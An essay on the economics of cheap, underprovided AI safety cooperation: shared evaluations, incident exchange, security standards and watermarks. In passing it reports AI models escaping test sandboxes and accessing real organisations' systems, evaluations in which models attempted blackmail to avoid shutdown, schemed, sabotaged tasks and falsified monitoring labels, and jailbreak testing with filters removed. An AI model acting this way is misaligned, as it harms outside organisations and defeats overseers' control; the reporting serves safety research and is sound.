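# Safety measures that cost competing AI developers almost nothing, and why they remain underprovided

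## What a nearly free safety measure is

AI developers, the companies that train AI models, compete hard, but some steps that would make their models safer cost each of them very little and would help all of them and the public. Developers can test each other's models, tell each other about failures, agree on common security standards, and mark AI output so that any company's tools can read the mark. They already do some of this, but less of it, and later, than one would expect given how little it costs.

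Suppose a developer discovers that a test environment it thought was isolated could reach the internet. Its rivals run the same kind of tests, so they probably have the same problem somewhere. Writing down what happened and sending it to them would take an afternoon.

Something close to this happened in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing its own test records, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases it had found by 30 July.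 In each, a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Two of the three organisations did not know about the access until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

OpenAI's models exploited a flaw to get out, while Anthropic's had internet access all along because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm it worked with on the tests. Despite this difference, the news was useful because it gave Anthropic a reason to look. In August the company found a fourth case, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates to January, about seven months earlier. An earlier warning from anyone might have led Anthropic to find it sooner.

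Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Strict examples are rare in business because nearly everything takes up somebody's time, and even the afternoon spent on the warning is a cost to the sender. A nearly free measure is a safety measure whose direct cost to each developer is small compared with the joint benefit, so it comes close to a Pareto improvement. Because the comparison is with the joint benefit, a measure can meet this definition without benefiting the company that pays for it.

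A spillover (economists usually say "externality") is a benefit or harm that one developer's action has for others who did not pay for it or agree to it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate the harmful kind with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. They expect companies to do too little to prevent harmful spillovers and too little to produce helpful ones, because a company doesn't bear all of the harm or receive all of the benefit. Developers that receive helpful spillovers can free-ride, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it, for example by reading everyone's warnings and sending none. A measure is underprovided when the group gets less of it, or gets it later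 or from fewer parties, than would be best for the group as a whole, even if the group gets quite a lot of it.

### The four measures

A shared evaluation is a safety test that several developers run on each other's models or in a common form. Each developer spends staff time and gives outsiders access to its model. The developer whose model is tested benefits most directly, because a rival's testers may catch what its own staff miss. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives avoiding such blind spots as a main reason for testing across companies.

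Incident exchange means that developers tell each other about failures, near misses, attacks and vulnerabilities. The sender spends time and perhaps suffers embarrassment, while the receivers and the people whom a repeat of the failure would have harmed benefit. This may even out over a few years, because today's sender is likely to need another developer's warning later.

Common security standards are agreed rules on matters such as protecting a trained model from theft. Developers spend time drafting the standard and then make any upgrades it requires. The cost of these upgrades varies widely, and a company that already meets the standard has none to make. Customers, auditors and governments can then assess every developer against the same rules.

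An interoperable watermark is a mark in an AI model's output that tools from companies other than the model's developer can detect. The developer pays to add the mark and to let outsiders read it, but most of the benefit goes to websites, newsrooms and readers who want to know whether a machine made what they are looking at.

Felstead's list of possible collaborations also includes an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Whatever its merits, such a pause does not count as a nearly free measure.

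### Who would have to act

Frontier developers, which train the most capable models, matter most here. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which Elon Musk merged into SpaceX, as China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) reported in May.

All of them except SpaceXAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting standards for the safety and security of frontier AI, advancing the science behind them, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum focuses on large dangers to the public, above all chemical, biological, radiological and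 nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board. It does not lobby. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information.

The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions partly explain which developers are missing. According to its *Membership* page, a company must prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. The capability requirement is lower than it sounds, because the Forum counts as "frontier" any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. But a small company will struggle to provide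 the funding, and probably to operate at the required scale. No Chinese developer is a member either.

SpaceXAI is a different case, since size can hardly be what keeps it out of the Frontier Model Forum. It is also willing to deal with other companies. On the day Musk announced the end of xAI as a separate company, a SpaceXAI statement on xAI's website disclosed an agreement to give Anthropic, a direct competitor, access to one of its supercomputers. In July 2026 SpaceXAI became a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia set up to promote open research and openly available models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). But warnings shared among the other six companies still do not reach SpaceXAI. The Forum seems aware of this problem. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 announced plans to try sharing information with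 frontier companies that are not members.

Government testing bodies give developers a way to have outsiders examine a model without handing it to a competitor. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to AI Law Wiki's *News Google MS xAI CAISI Early Model Access May 2026* (2026), five major developers, including xAI, voluntarily let CAISI test models before release. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and reported an incident from that work.

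Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create another organisation, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. As of September, nobody had spelled out what it could do to a company that ignored it.

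### Why a race does not obviously explain the shortfall

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, explain why AI developers might invest too little in safety. In most industries, buyers, courts and regulators punish unsafe products. They think this is the most likely reason drug companies don't compete by cutting back on safety, even though those companies also benefit from reaching the market early. These pressures look weaker for AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a neural network is, much of the harm would fall on people who didn't buy the product, and little regulation was aimed at AI in 2019.

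When developers compete and coming first is worth more than coming second, a developer can improve its expected place by spending less on safety and moving faster. That lowers its rivals' expected places, so they cut safety spending too. Each company ends up roughly where it would have been anyway, but with a more dangerous system. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would be better off if all the developers cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to.

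The paper puts this as a game between two companies, each of which either develops responsibly ("cooperates") or does not ("defects"). From one company's side there are four possible payoffs. Call them *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Let *p* be the probability, in its own estimate, that the other will cooperate. Then it is rational to cooperate when

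*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Cooperation is therefore more likely when there is more trust (a higher *p*), a larger shared gain (*a*), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (*b*), a smaller reward for defecting while the other side cooperates (*c*), and a worse outcome when everyone defects (*d*).

The authors are open about how much they assume. Their argument needs at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and they acknowledge work suggesting that latecomers often do better. They treat cooperation as all or nothing, though in practice it comes in degrees. They also model the companies as interacting only once, which makes the outlook too gloomy, since companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward good behaviour and retaliate against bad. They leave open whether an AI race will produce a collective action problem at all.

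For costly precautions, though, the account is persuasive. A developer that delays a release for three months of testing while its rival ships may lose customers it never wins back. This makes *b* very low for the developer that waits and *c* high for the rival that ships.

When a measure is cheap, cooperation can be rational even for a company with little confidence in its rival. Suppose a measure works only if both companies join, such as a watermark that each can read in the other's output, and that it costs each company 1 and brings each 100 if both take part. A company then gets 99 if both join (*a*), −1 if it joins alone (*b*), and zero if it stays out (*c* and *d*). Cooperation is rational as soon as *p*, the probability that the rival joins, exceeds 1 per cent. If the measure cost 60, *p* would have to exceed 60 per cent. Situations in which each party would join if confident that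 enough others will, and otherwise stays out, are called assurance problems. In theory, a low cost nearly eliminates such problems.

Cooperation is harder when a warning benefits only the receiver. Suppose sending it leaves the sender worse off by 1 and the receiver better off by 100. Then *a* is 99, *b* is −1, *c* is 100 and *d* is 0, so staying silent beats sending by 1, however much the companies trust each other. Free-riding can therefore prevent even a nearly free measure. But because the margin is only 1, almost any added incentive would make sending the better choice, such as the hope of a warning in return next month, some public credit, or employees' desire to prevent a disaster. Askell and colleagues stress that companies consist of people who care what their products do to others.

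A race between developers readily explains why one would skip a precaution that takes months, but it is much less clear why one would skip a precaution that takes an afternoon. A decent reply is that if a company cares about its rank, it benefits from a rival's setback, so it gives up much more than an afternoon when it sends a warning that prevents one. Some executives may well think this way. However, Askell and colleagues list an unwarranted focus on relative gains among the misconceptions worth correcting, and the reply has less force against a measure that all developers adopt together and that burdens them about equally, since their ranking would stay about the same.

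Fear of antitrust law may help explain why developers underprovide these measures. The law bars competitors from colluding, for instance on prices, and a cautious legal department may prefer that staff not talk to rivals at all. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter cooperation on safety even if the worry has no good legal basis.

Another is transaction costs, meaning the time, money and attention needed to reach, run and police an agreement, apart from the cost of the measure itself. The Frontier Model Forum had a mandate from its first day to set up information-sharing, and its members signed their agreement twenty months later. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover and what legal protection it needed.

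Developers also have signalling worries, meaning they fear that joining, reporting or testing will reveal a weakness or a secret to rivals, customers, courts or regulators. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that information sharing soon loses its value if participants expect it to lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

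Or the measures may be more burdensome than they appear. In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts. After the fourth incident came to light, it widened the search to roughly 481 million. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine more closely. Anthropic also suspended every cybersecurity test that might have been able to reach the public internet.

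## Checking that a measure is cheap and finding what blocks it

Sending a warning takes an afternoon, but that doesn't include the work of the company that has to act on it. Anyone who wants rival developers to adopt a measure should first add up everything it would require of them, and then ask why they haven't already adopted it. The reason matters because a company that is waiting for its rivals needs a different remedy from one whose lawyers haven't read the draft agreement.

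### Counting costs and benefits

It helps to express every cost in one unit, such as millions of dollars a year. The direct costs are staff, computing and delay. For a shared evaluation, these are the testers' salaries, the computing the tests use, and any delay to the release. Askell and colleagues add two costs that are easy to forget. A precaution can make a product perform worse, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car, or rule out a profitable product altogether. A watermark that made a model's prose slightly clumsier would have the first of these costs.

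Delay can easily outweigh a measure's other direct costs, so it is worth checking whether the measure has to delay the release. Testing by a rival may add no time if it runs alongside the developer's own tests. But it may add weeks if the release has to wait for the rival to finish, and then the measure is probably no longer nearly free.

Some of the work a measure requires is easy to overlook because it rarely has a budget line. Lawyers have to check whether the arrangement could breach antitrust law or customer contracts, or lead to lawsuits. Somebody senior has to approve it, and senior people have little attention to spare during a race, so a decision that needs an hour of a chief executive's time may wait for months.

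Another risk is disclosure, which one can estimate very roughly as the chance of a leak times the damage it would do. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gives examples from computer security. In January 2003 a firm called Next Generation Software Services complained that CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting internet security problems, had given third parties, including potential competitors, information about vulnerabilities the firm had reported. The firm cut its ties with CERT. In another case a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

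We can call these hidden costs friction. Two useful things to record are whether a company faces the friction once or every year, and whether one company can remove it for the others. A legal opinion that six developers can all use is much cheaper than six separate opinions.

An estimate of the measure's benefits needs to separate those to the adopter, to each of the other developers, and to the public, because a company will weigh them very differently. The public's benefit helps determine whether the measure is worth having, but a company that cares mainly about profit will give it little weight.

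Adopting a safety measure can also benefit a developer in ways unrelated to accidents, such as by attracting recruits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but the effect is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers.

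Most of these figures will be guesses, but guesses are often good enough. A better estimate is unnecessary if the conclusion would still hold with double the costs and half the benefits.

### A measure that pays for everyone except whoever goes first

Suppose six developers are considering a measure with a direct cost of 0.1 each. A developer that adopts it gains 0.3 and gives each of the other five a benefit of 0.4. Getting started involves friction of 0.5.

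One adoption is worth 0.3 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.3 to the group, or twenty-three times its direct cost, so the measure easily counts as nearly free. But a developer that acts alone gets

0.3 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3

If all six adopt it, pay the friction once and split the bill, each gets

0.3 + 5 × 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.5/6 ≈ 2.1

Each company correctly calculates that acting alone would cost it $300,000, so none of them acts, and each forgoes about $2.1 million.

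Without the friction, a developer acting alone would gain 0.2, so all six would adopt the measure without any agreement. Any friction above 0.2 stops them. Small frictions can block cheap measures because each developer compares the friction with its own net gain, which is small when most of the benefit goes to others. Here the friction of 0.5 is more than twice the developer's 0.2, though modest compared with the group's 2.3.

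The economist Ronald Coase made transaction costs central to problems of this kind. His 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost* argues that if bargaining were free, people affected by a spillover would strike a deal whenever there was a gain to divide. In reality, the costs of bargaining can use up the gain.

Oliver Williamson, who built on Coase's work, stressed the problems that can arise after parties sign a contract. No contract covers every contingency, and a party may exploit the gaps once its partner has made investments that are worth little outside the deal. A developer that builds its reporting system around a joint scheme faces this risk if the others lose interest. This is one reason for companies to set up a standing body instead of signing one contract after another. A common body also reduces the number of agreements six developers need from fifteen, one for each pair, to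 one.

Six is a small number, which ought to help. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson attacked the belief that groups act whenever their members would all benefit. His argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts, because it implied that no self-interested person would contribute to a public good. But Olson made exceptions for coercion, for special incentives and for small groups. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to cover the whole cost, and then it is worth that member's while to pay even if nobody else does. The condition is

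*F* > *C* / *V*

where *F* is the member's share of the group's gain, *C* is the total cost of providing the good and *V* is the group's gain. For a developer acting alone in the example, *F* is 0.3/2.3, or about 13 per cent. With friction, *C*/*V* is 0.6/2.3, or about 26 per cent, and the developer stays out. Without friction it is about 4 per cent, and the developer goes ahead.

The prospects improve if one company's payment can remove the obstacle for the rest. If one developer commissions the legal work for 0.5 and shares it for free, the other five can adopt the measure with no friction. Each gains 0.2 by doing so, so they will. The company that paid ends up with 2.3 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.7, which makes paying the whole bill a good investment. But it would have got 2.2 if a rival had paid, so all six may wait for another to pay.

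Olson expected the member with the most at stake to contribute first and do more than its share. He also expected even small groups to provide too little, because each member stops contributing once doing more would take more from it than it would gain. Frontier developers seem roughly to fit this pattern, since they cooperate, but less than would be best for them.

Frontier developers also fit Olson's theory awkwardly because they belong to both of the kinds of group he distinguished. In his account, firms in a market want fewer rivals, while groups that provide a shared benefit usually welcome new members because more people can share the cost. Frontier developers want every competitor to join a safety scheme, but they would also be happy to see some of those competitors go out of business.

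### A measure that works only if enough others join

Now suppose the benefit of 0.3 arrives only if enough other developers take part. Watermarks are a bit like this, since websites have little reason to look for a mark that most AI output lacks. So are weakest-link security problems, in which the least careful company determines how safe the whole group is. The developer pays its 0.1 whatever the others do. If *p* is its estimate of the chance that enough of them join, it should join when

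0.3*p* > 0.1

which means when *p* is above 1/3. With added friction of 0.15 the total cost is 0.25, and *p* has to exceed 0.25/0.3, or 5/6. An extra $150,000 has turned a bet that a fairly pessimistic company would take into one that needs something close to confidence. At friction of 0.2 the cost equals the benefit, and even certainty isn't enough.

Here the benefit is only three times the direct cost, compared with a hundred times in the earlier watermark example, so trust matters a lot. A measure can be very cheap for the group and still leave each company with a thin margin of benefit over cost.

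Confidence of 5/6 is also harder to reach than it sounds. If the measure needs all five of the other developers and each decides independently, a developer has to think each of them about 96 per cent likely to join, compared with about 80 per cent without the friction. Because every developer faces this friction, it makes each one less likely to join while raising the confidence each needs in the others.

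Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard when a better one is available. It can't if the firms have identical preferences and complete information, because each firm can work out that the others will follow, so one of them switches. If the firms are unsure what the others want, they may stay with the old standard even when they would all prefer to switch, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". If the change has to be gradual, early adopters also bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else.

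This is fairly encouraging for someone trying to spread a cheap measure, because conversation can reduce uncertainty about other companies' intentions. Farrell and Saloner discuss how far communication can solve the problem. An organiser could start by asking each developer privately whether it would join if four others did. If all six say yes, telling them so would remove most of the uncertainty.

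### Sharing that costs nothing and still doesn't happen

In both examples, a developer would adopt the measure once the friction was gone or the others had joined. Free-riding is harder to fix. If the adopter's own benefit in the six-developer example falls from 0.3 to 0.05, a developer loses 0.05 by adopting the measure, whatever the others do and even with no friction. Yet if all six adopted it, each would gain about 1.95 before friction. Better paperwork and more trust won't help here, just as they don't help with a warning that benefits only its receiver.

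*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) shows that firms can free-ride even when sharing information has no direct cost to the sender. In its model, two firms choose how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. The model also assumes that neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach, which removes the most obvious motive for not sharing.

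Enforced sharing reduces the sum of security spending and expected losses for both firms. In a numerical example, a firm that receives information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56. It ends up slightly less secure, but it saves more than its expected losses increase.

If the two firms decide for themselves how much information to share, the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing. This is because a firm that receives useful information spends less on its own security, and so has less to offer the sender in return.

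How well this model applies to AI depends on what the receiver does with the information. It probably fits shared tools and test methods, because a developer that gets a good test from a rival can skip building its own. But it fits warnings badly. When Anthropic heard about OpenAI's escaped models, it did much more checking.

Gordon and colleagues also work out a solution in which the organisation that runs the exchange charges each firm for the other's actual losses from breaches, and pays it a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would be if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm then acts as if all the losses were its own. The organisation would have to know every member's vulnerabilities and potential losses, which they acknowledge is an extreme case. Subsidies, cheaper insurance and regulation are other possibilities, but a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches.

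Gal-Or and Ghose get a more hopeful result from different assumptions. In their model, two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Sharing makes customers more confident in the products, so demand grows and the firms have less need to undercut each other. When one firm shares more, the other wants to share more too, and if one commits before the other chooses, both do more. Sharing is also more valuable when the two products are close substitutes, so fierce competition isn't by itself a reason to withhold information.

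The firms still share less than would be best for society, and some of their gain comes from weaker price competition, which doesn't benefit their customers. The result also weakens if the shared information lowers a rival's cost per sale, because the rival can then charge less.

Both papers present mathematical models and call for empirical studies. For a particular AI measure, much depends on whether a bad incident at one company sends its customers to a competitor or makes customers everywhere put off buying. A developer's sales staff can probably say which. A developer can profit from a rival's incident if customers switch, but if they all hold back, a warning that prevents the incident protects the sender's own sales.

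The leaks that Gal-Or and Ghose describe point to another obstacle, private information, which is something relevant that one party knows and the others don't. A developer that has found an embarrassing failure in its own tests may turn down a cheap reporting scheme for a reason it can't give without revealing the failure. Outsiders will draw conclusions from its silence, and economists study such inferences in disclosure theory.

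### Finding which problem is the block

Four questions, asked in order about one developer, will usually identify the main problem.

1. Would it adopt the measure by itself if the legal work, approvals and negotiation cost it nothing? If so, transaction costs are the block.
2. If not, would it adopt the measure if it were certain that enough others would? If so, it has an assurance problem.
3. If the others went ahead, would it rather stay out and enjoy the benefit? If so, it is free-riding.
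4. Do the estimates imply that it should join, while it refuses without a convincing reason? Then it probably knows something that the estimates leave out. One test is to offer a version that reveals less, for example with reports that don't name the company.

Real cases are often mixed, and an assurance problem can be hard to tell from free-riding, since a company that intends to free-ride has an incentive to say it is only waiting for the others. Askell and colleagues compare the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. They point out that any change to the payoffs that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true. So if an organiser can't tell which problem it faces, a remedy strong enough for free-riding is the safer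 choice. That remedy will usually be more expensive, though, and an organiser with little money might reasonably try reassurance first.

### Does slow adoption prove the measure was never cheap?

A sceptic could argue that this checking is unnecessary because companies know their own business. If they haven't adopted a measure that has been available for two years, it must cost more than it is worth, and the outsiders who call it cheap have missed something.

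Outsiders often underestimate the burdens of a measure because they don't see a developer's legal advice or incident files, and they tend to forget how little time senior people have. Slow adoption is a good reason to check again for hidden burdens.

The argument fails as a proof, though. Slow adoption shows at most that the measure isn't currently worthwhile for each company, given what it expects the others to do. That is true of the six developers, each of which would lose 0.3 by adopting alone, while together they forgo about $12.7 million. Farrell and Saloner, and Gordon and colleagues, likewise describe firms that don't move even when moving together would make them all better off.

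The sceptic is right that permanent friction should be counted with the direct costs when judging whether a measure is cheap. But even if each of the six developers had to pay the full 0.5 in friction separately every year, each would still gain 1.7 if they all took part. Friction would have to reach 2.2 per developer, or twenty-two times the direct cost, before the measure stopped being worthwhile. A good deal of friction is also temporary, because once lawyers have drafted an agreement, the next company can sign the same text.

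The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If friction was the problem, adoption of the same measure should speed up soon after the friction is removed. If the measure was expensive, companies should keep refusing it or adopt a weaker version. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement once the legal groundwork was done, which fits the friction explanation. This is weak evidence, because signing requires little of them and doesn't show how much they went on to share.

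If we count whatever stopped a company as a cost, the objection can never be wrong, but it also no longer helps anyone decide whether to hire a lawyer, reassure the other developers or drop the idea.

### A measure that really is expensive

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance capabilities to projects focused on areas such as alignment.

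The direct burden of the pause is large, and most of it is probably delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. But the friction is close to zero, because Anthropic didn't have to persuade rivals or negotiate a common text, and a company that slows down by itself isn't colluding with anyone.

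Rivals have little reason to copy the six-week delay. A company that keeps going gains on one that slows down, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. According to a summary published by Fudan University, Anthropic had similarly argued that a laboratory that fully paused alone would fall behind and achieve much less than a joint pause would. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted the leading laboratories to take part in any pause and to have a credible way of showing that they had slowed down. A six-week delay is much milder than a full pause, which may be why Anthropic was willing to go first.

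Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway, in which case it gave up very little. Another replied that faking a delay so publicly would probably tempt an insider to expose it. Neither commenter had any evidence from inside the company.

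If Amodei's account is roughly right, the delay also counts against the view that companies are slow to adopt safety measures because they are expensive. Anthropic could take on an expensive delay without anyone else's agreement. But the members of the Frontier Model Forum took twenty months to agree to exchange safety information, which surely sets each of them back far less than losing six weeks in a race.

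## Running shared evaluations across rival developers

Shared evaluations should be among the easier measures to carry out, because a developer can test a rival's released model with little more than an account and a set of prompts. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), they published their findings simultaneously.

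### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) says OpenAI reached the Claude models through the public API, which any customer's software can use to send prompts to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the filters outside their models because these would have interfered with the tests.

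OpenAI compared the Claude models with four of its own. When it tried to trick models into revealing a secret password, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score. The Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give forbidden answers. OpenAI attributed most of that gap to mistakes by its automatic grader. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made more things up.

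OpenAI also tested each model 100 times on each of 13 scenarios designed with the outside evaluator Apollo Research. The scenarios give a model an incentive to break a promise, fake a result or sabotage a task and then lie about it. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest average rates of such scheming, and the overall rates for the two companies' models were almost the same.

Anthropic relied more on long conversations. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an AI investigator ran 50 investigations of each model, with about 100 turns per investigation, and staff built further scenarios by hand. Anthropic found o3 better behaved than its own Opus 4 on most measures. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often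 after little more than a direct request.

Every model sometimes flattered users, even to the point of endorsing delusions, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did so most. Every model also attempted blackmail to keep itself running when given a clear opportunity and a strong motive. The Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage, though mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. In extreme edge cases, o3 wrongly refused about 4 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

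Both companies warned against using these results to predict how the models behave in ordinary use, because they had designed the scenarios to be difficult and artificial. OpenAI also said it wasn't aiming for an exact comparison, since it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's.

OpenAI reported that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, which suggests the exercise revealed little that its own staff had missed. It did value some unfamiliar scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing. It also found the tests straightforward to run, which supports the view that shared evaluations require few resources.

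### The second exercise that never happened

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI and Anthropic had not repeated the exercise or brought in a third developer by early December 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the 2025 exercise but no later one among its articles up to July 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, reports the terms that the companies and their lawyers discussed earlier in 2026. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Each would have promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan,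 2026) cites coverage saying that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons".

Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, suggests two obstacles. One is liability, because a rival's written warning could become evidence in court. The other is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation seems a weak reason to refuse this deal, because any paying customer can already collect outputs from a released model, and a few thousand test answers add little to that.

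Several industry figures have supported cross-testing. An OpenAI co-founder called for developers to test rivals' models when the 2025 results came out, according to Briefly's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. Ehsan reports that Musk has since floated a similar proposal and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, praised cross-testing. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed several weeks of safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but his reported remarks didn't mention testing each other's models.

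Researchers have kept testing rivals' models without a reciprocal deal. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. Their group includes members from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. A formal exchange can still add explicit permission, relaxed filters, possibly access to unreleased models, and a chance for the tested company to correct mistakes.

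### Carrying out a shared evaluation

The quickest way to choose tests is for each company to bring its own, as in 2025. This also gives the best chance of surprising the other side. Common tests make scores easier to compare, but developers can train their models to pass them. Writing new tests together is probably the fairest option, though certainly the slowest. A sensible compromise is to use each company's own tests to look for problems and common tests for any ranking.

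A company's own tests can be biased because of how it made them. OpenAI took one set of prompts from people who had been trying to break particular OpenAI models, and replayed them to Claude. Prompts selected for fooling one model will tend to fool it more than others, so Claude's good score on that test is weak evidence that it was better. OpenAI acknowledged this, and also that it had developed most of the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. A company's tests can instead favour its own model if it has trained the model to pass them. In both cases, a warning sign is that a model's results on its developer's tests differ sharply from its results on a rival's tests of the same behaviour.

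**Developers should agree on model versions and access.** Testing an unreleased model is more useful because the developer can fix faults before release. But it also reveals more to a competitor and may delay the release. Testing a released model avoids both problems. Either way, the agreement should specify the exact version, whether reasoning is on, which tools the model has and where its instructions go.

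These settings can matter more than the differences between models. OpenAI asked models to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer, then tried to get them to reveal it. OpenAI's models can take instructions through a "developer message", but Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text-based set-up that departed from OpenAI's recommended practice and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. The simplest check is to let the tested company rerun a sample with its preferred settings. If the score rises sharply, the original result partly reflected the settings.

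Testers also need written permission, because developers' terms of service commonly restrict competitors' use of their models, and a tester probing for weaknesses can look much like an attacker or someone trying to copy the model. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the 2025 tests in a dispute over terms of use. A contract can exempt named staff and accounts from these restrictions for a fixed period. It can also forbid the tester to keep the data, as the abandoned 2026 draft did. The contract must comply with antitrust limits on what competitors may tell each other.

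**Testers need to decide whether to leave the outer safeguards on.** Testing with these filters off measures how the model itself behaves, which its developer needs to know to improve its training, while testing with them on measures what a malicious customer could get. Running a sample of the tests both ways takes little extra work and shows how much of the product's safety depends on the filters. With the filters off, the results may include usable instructions for a weapon, so testers have to store them securely.

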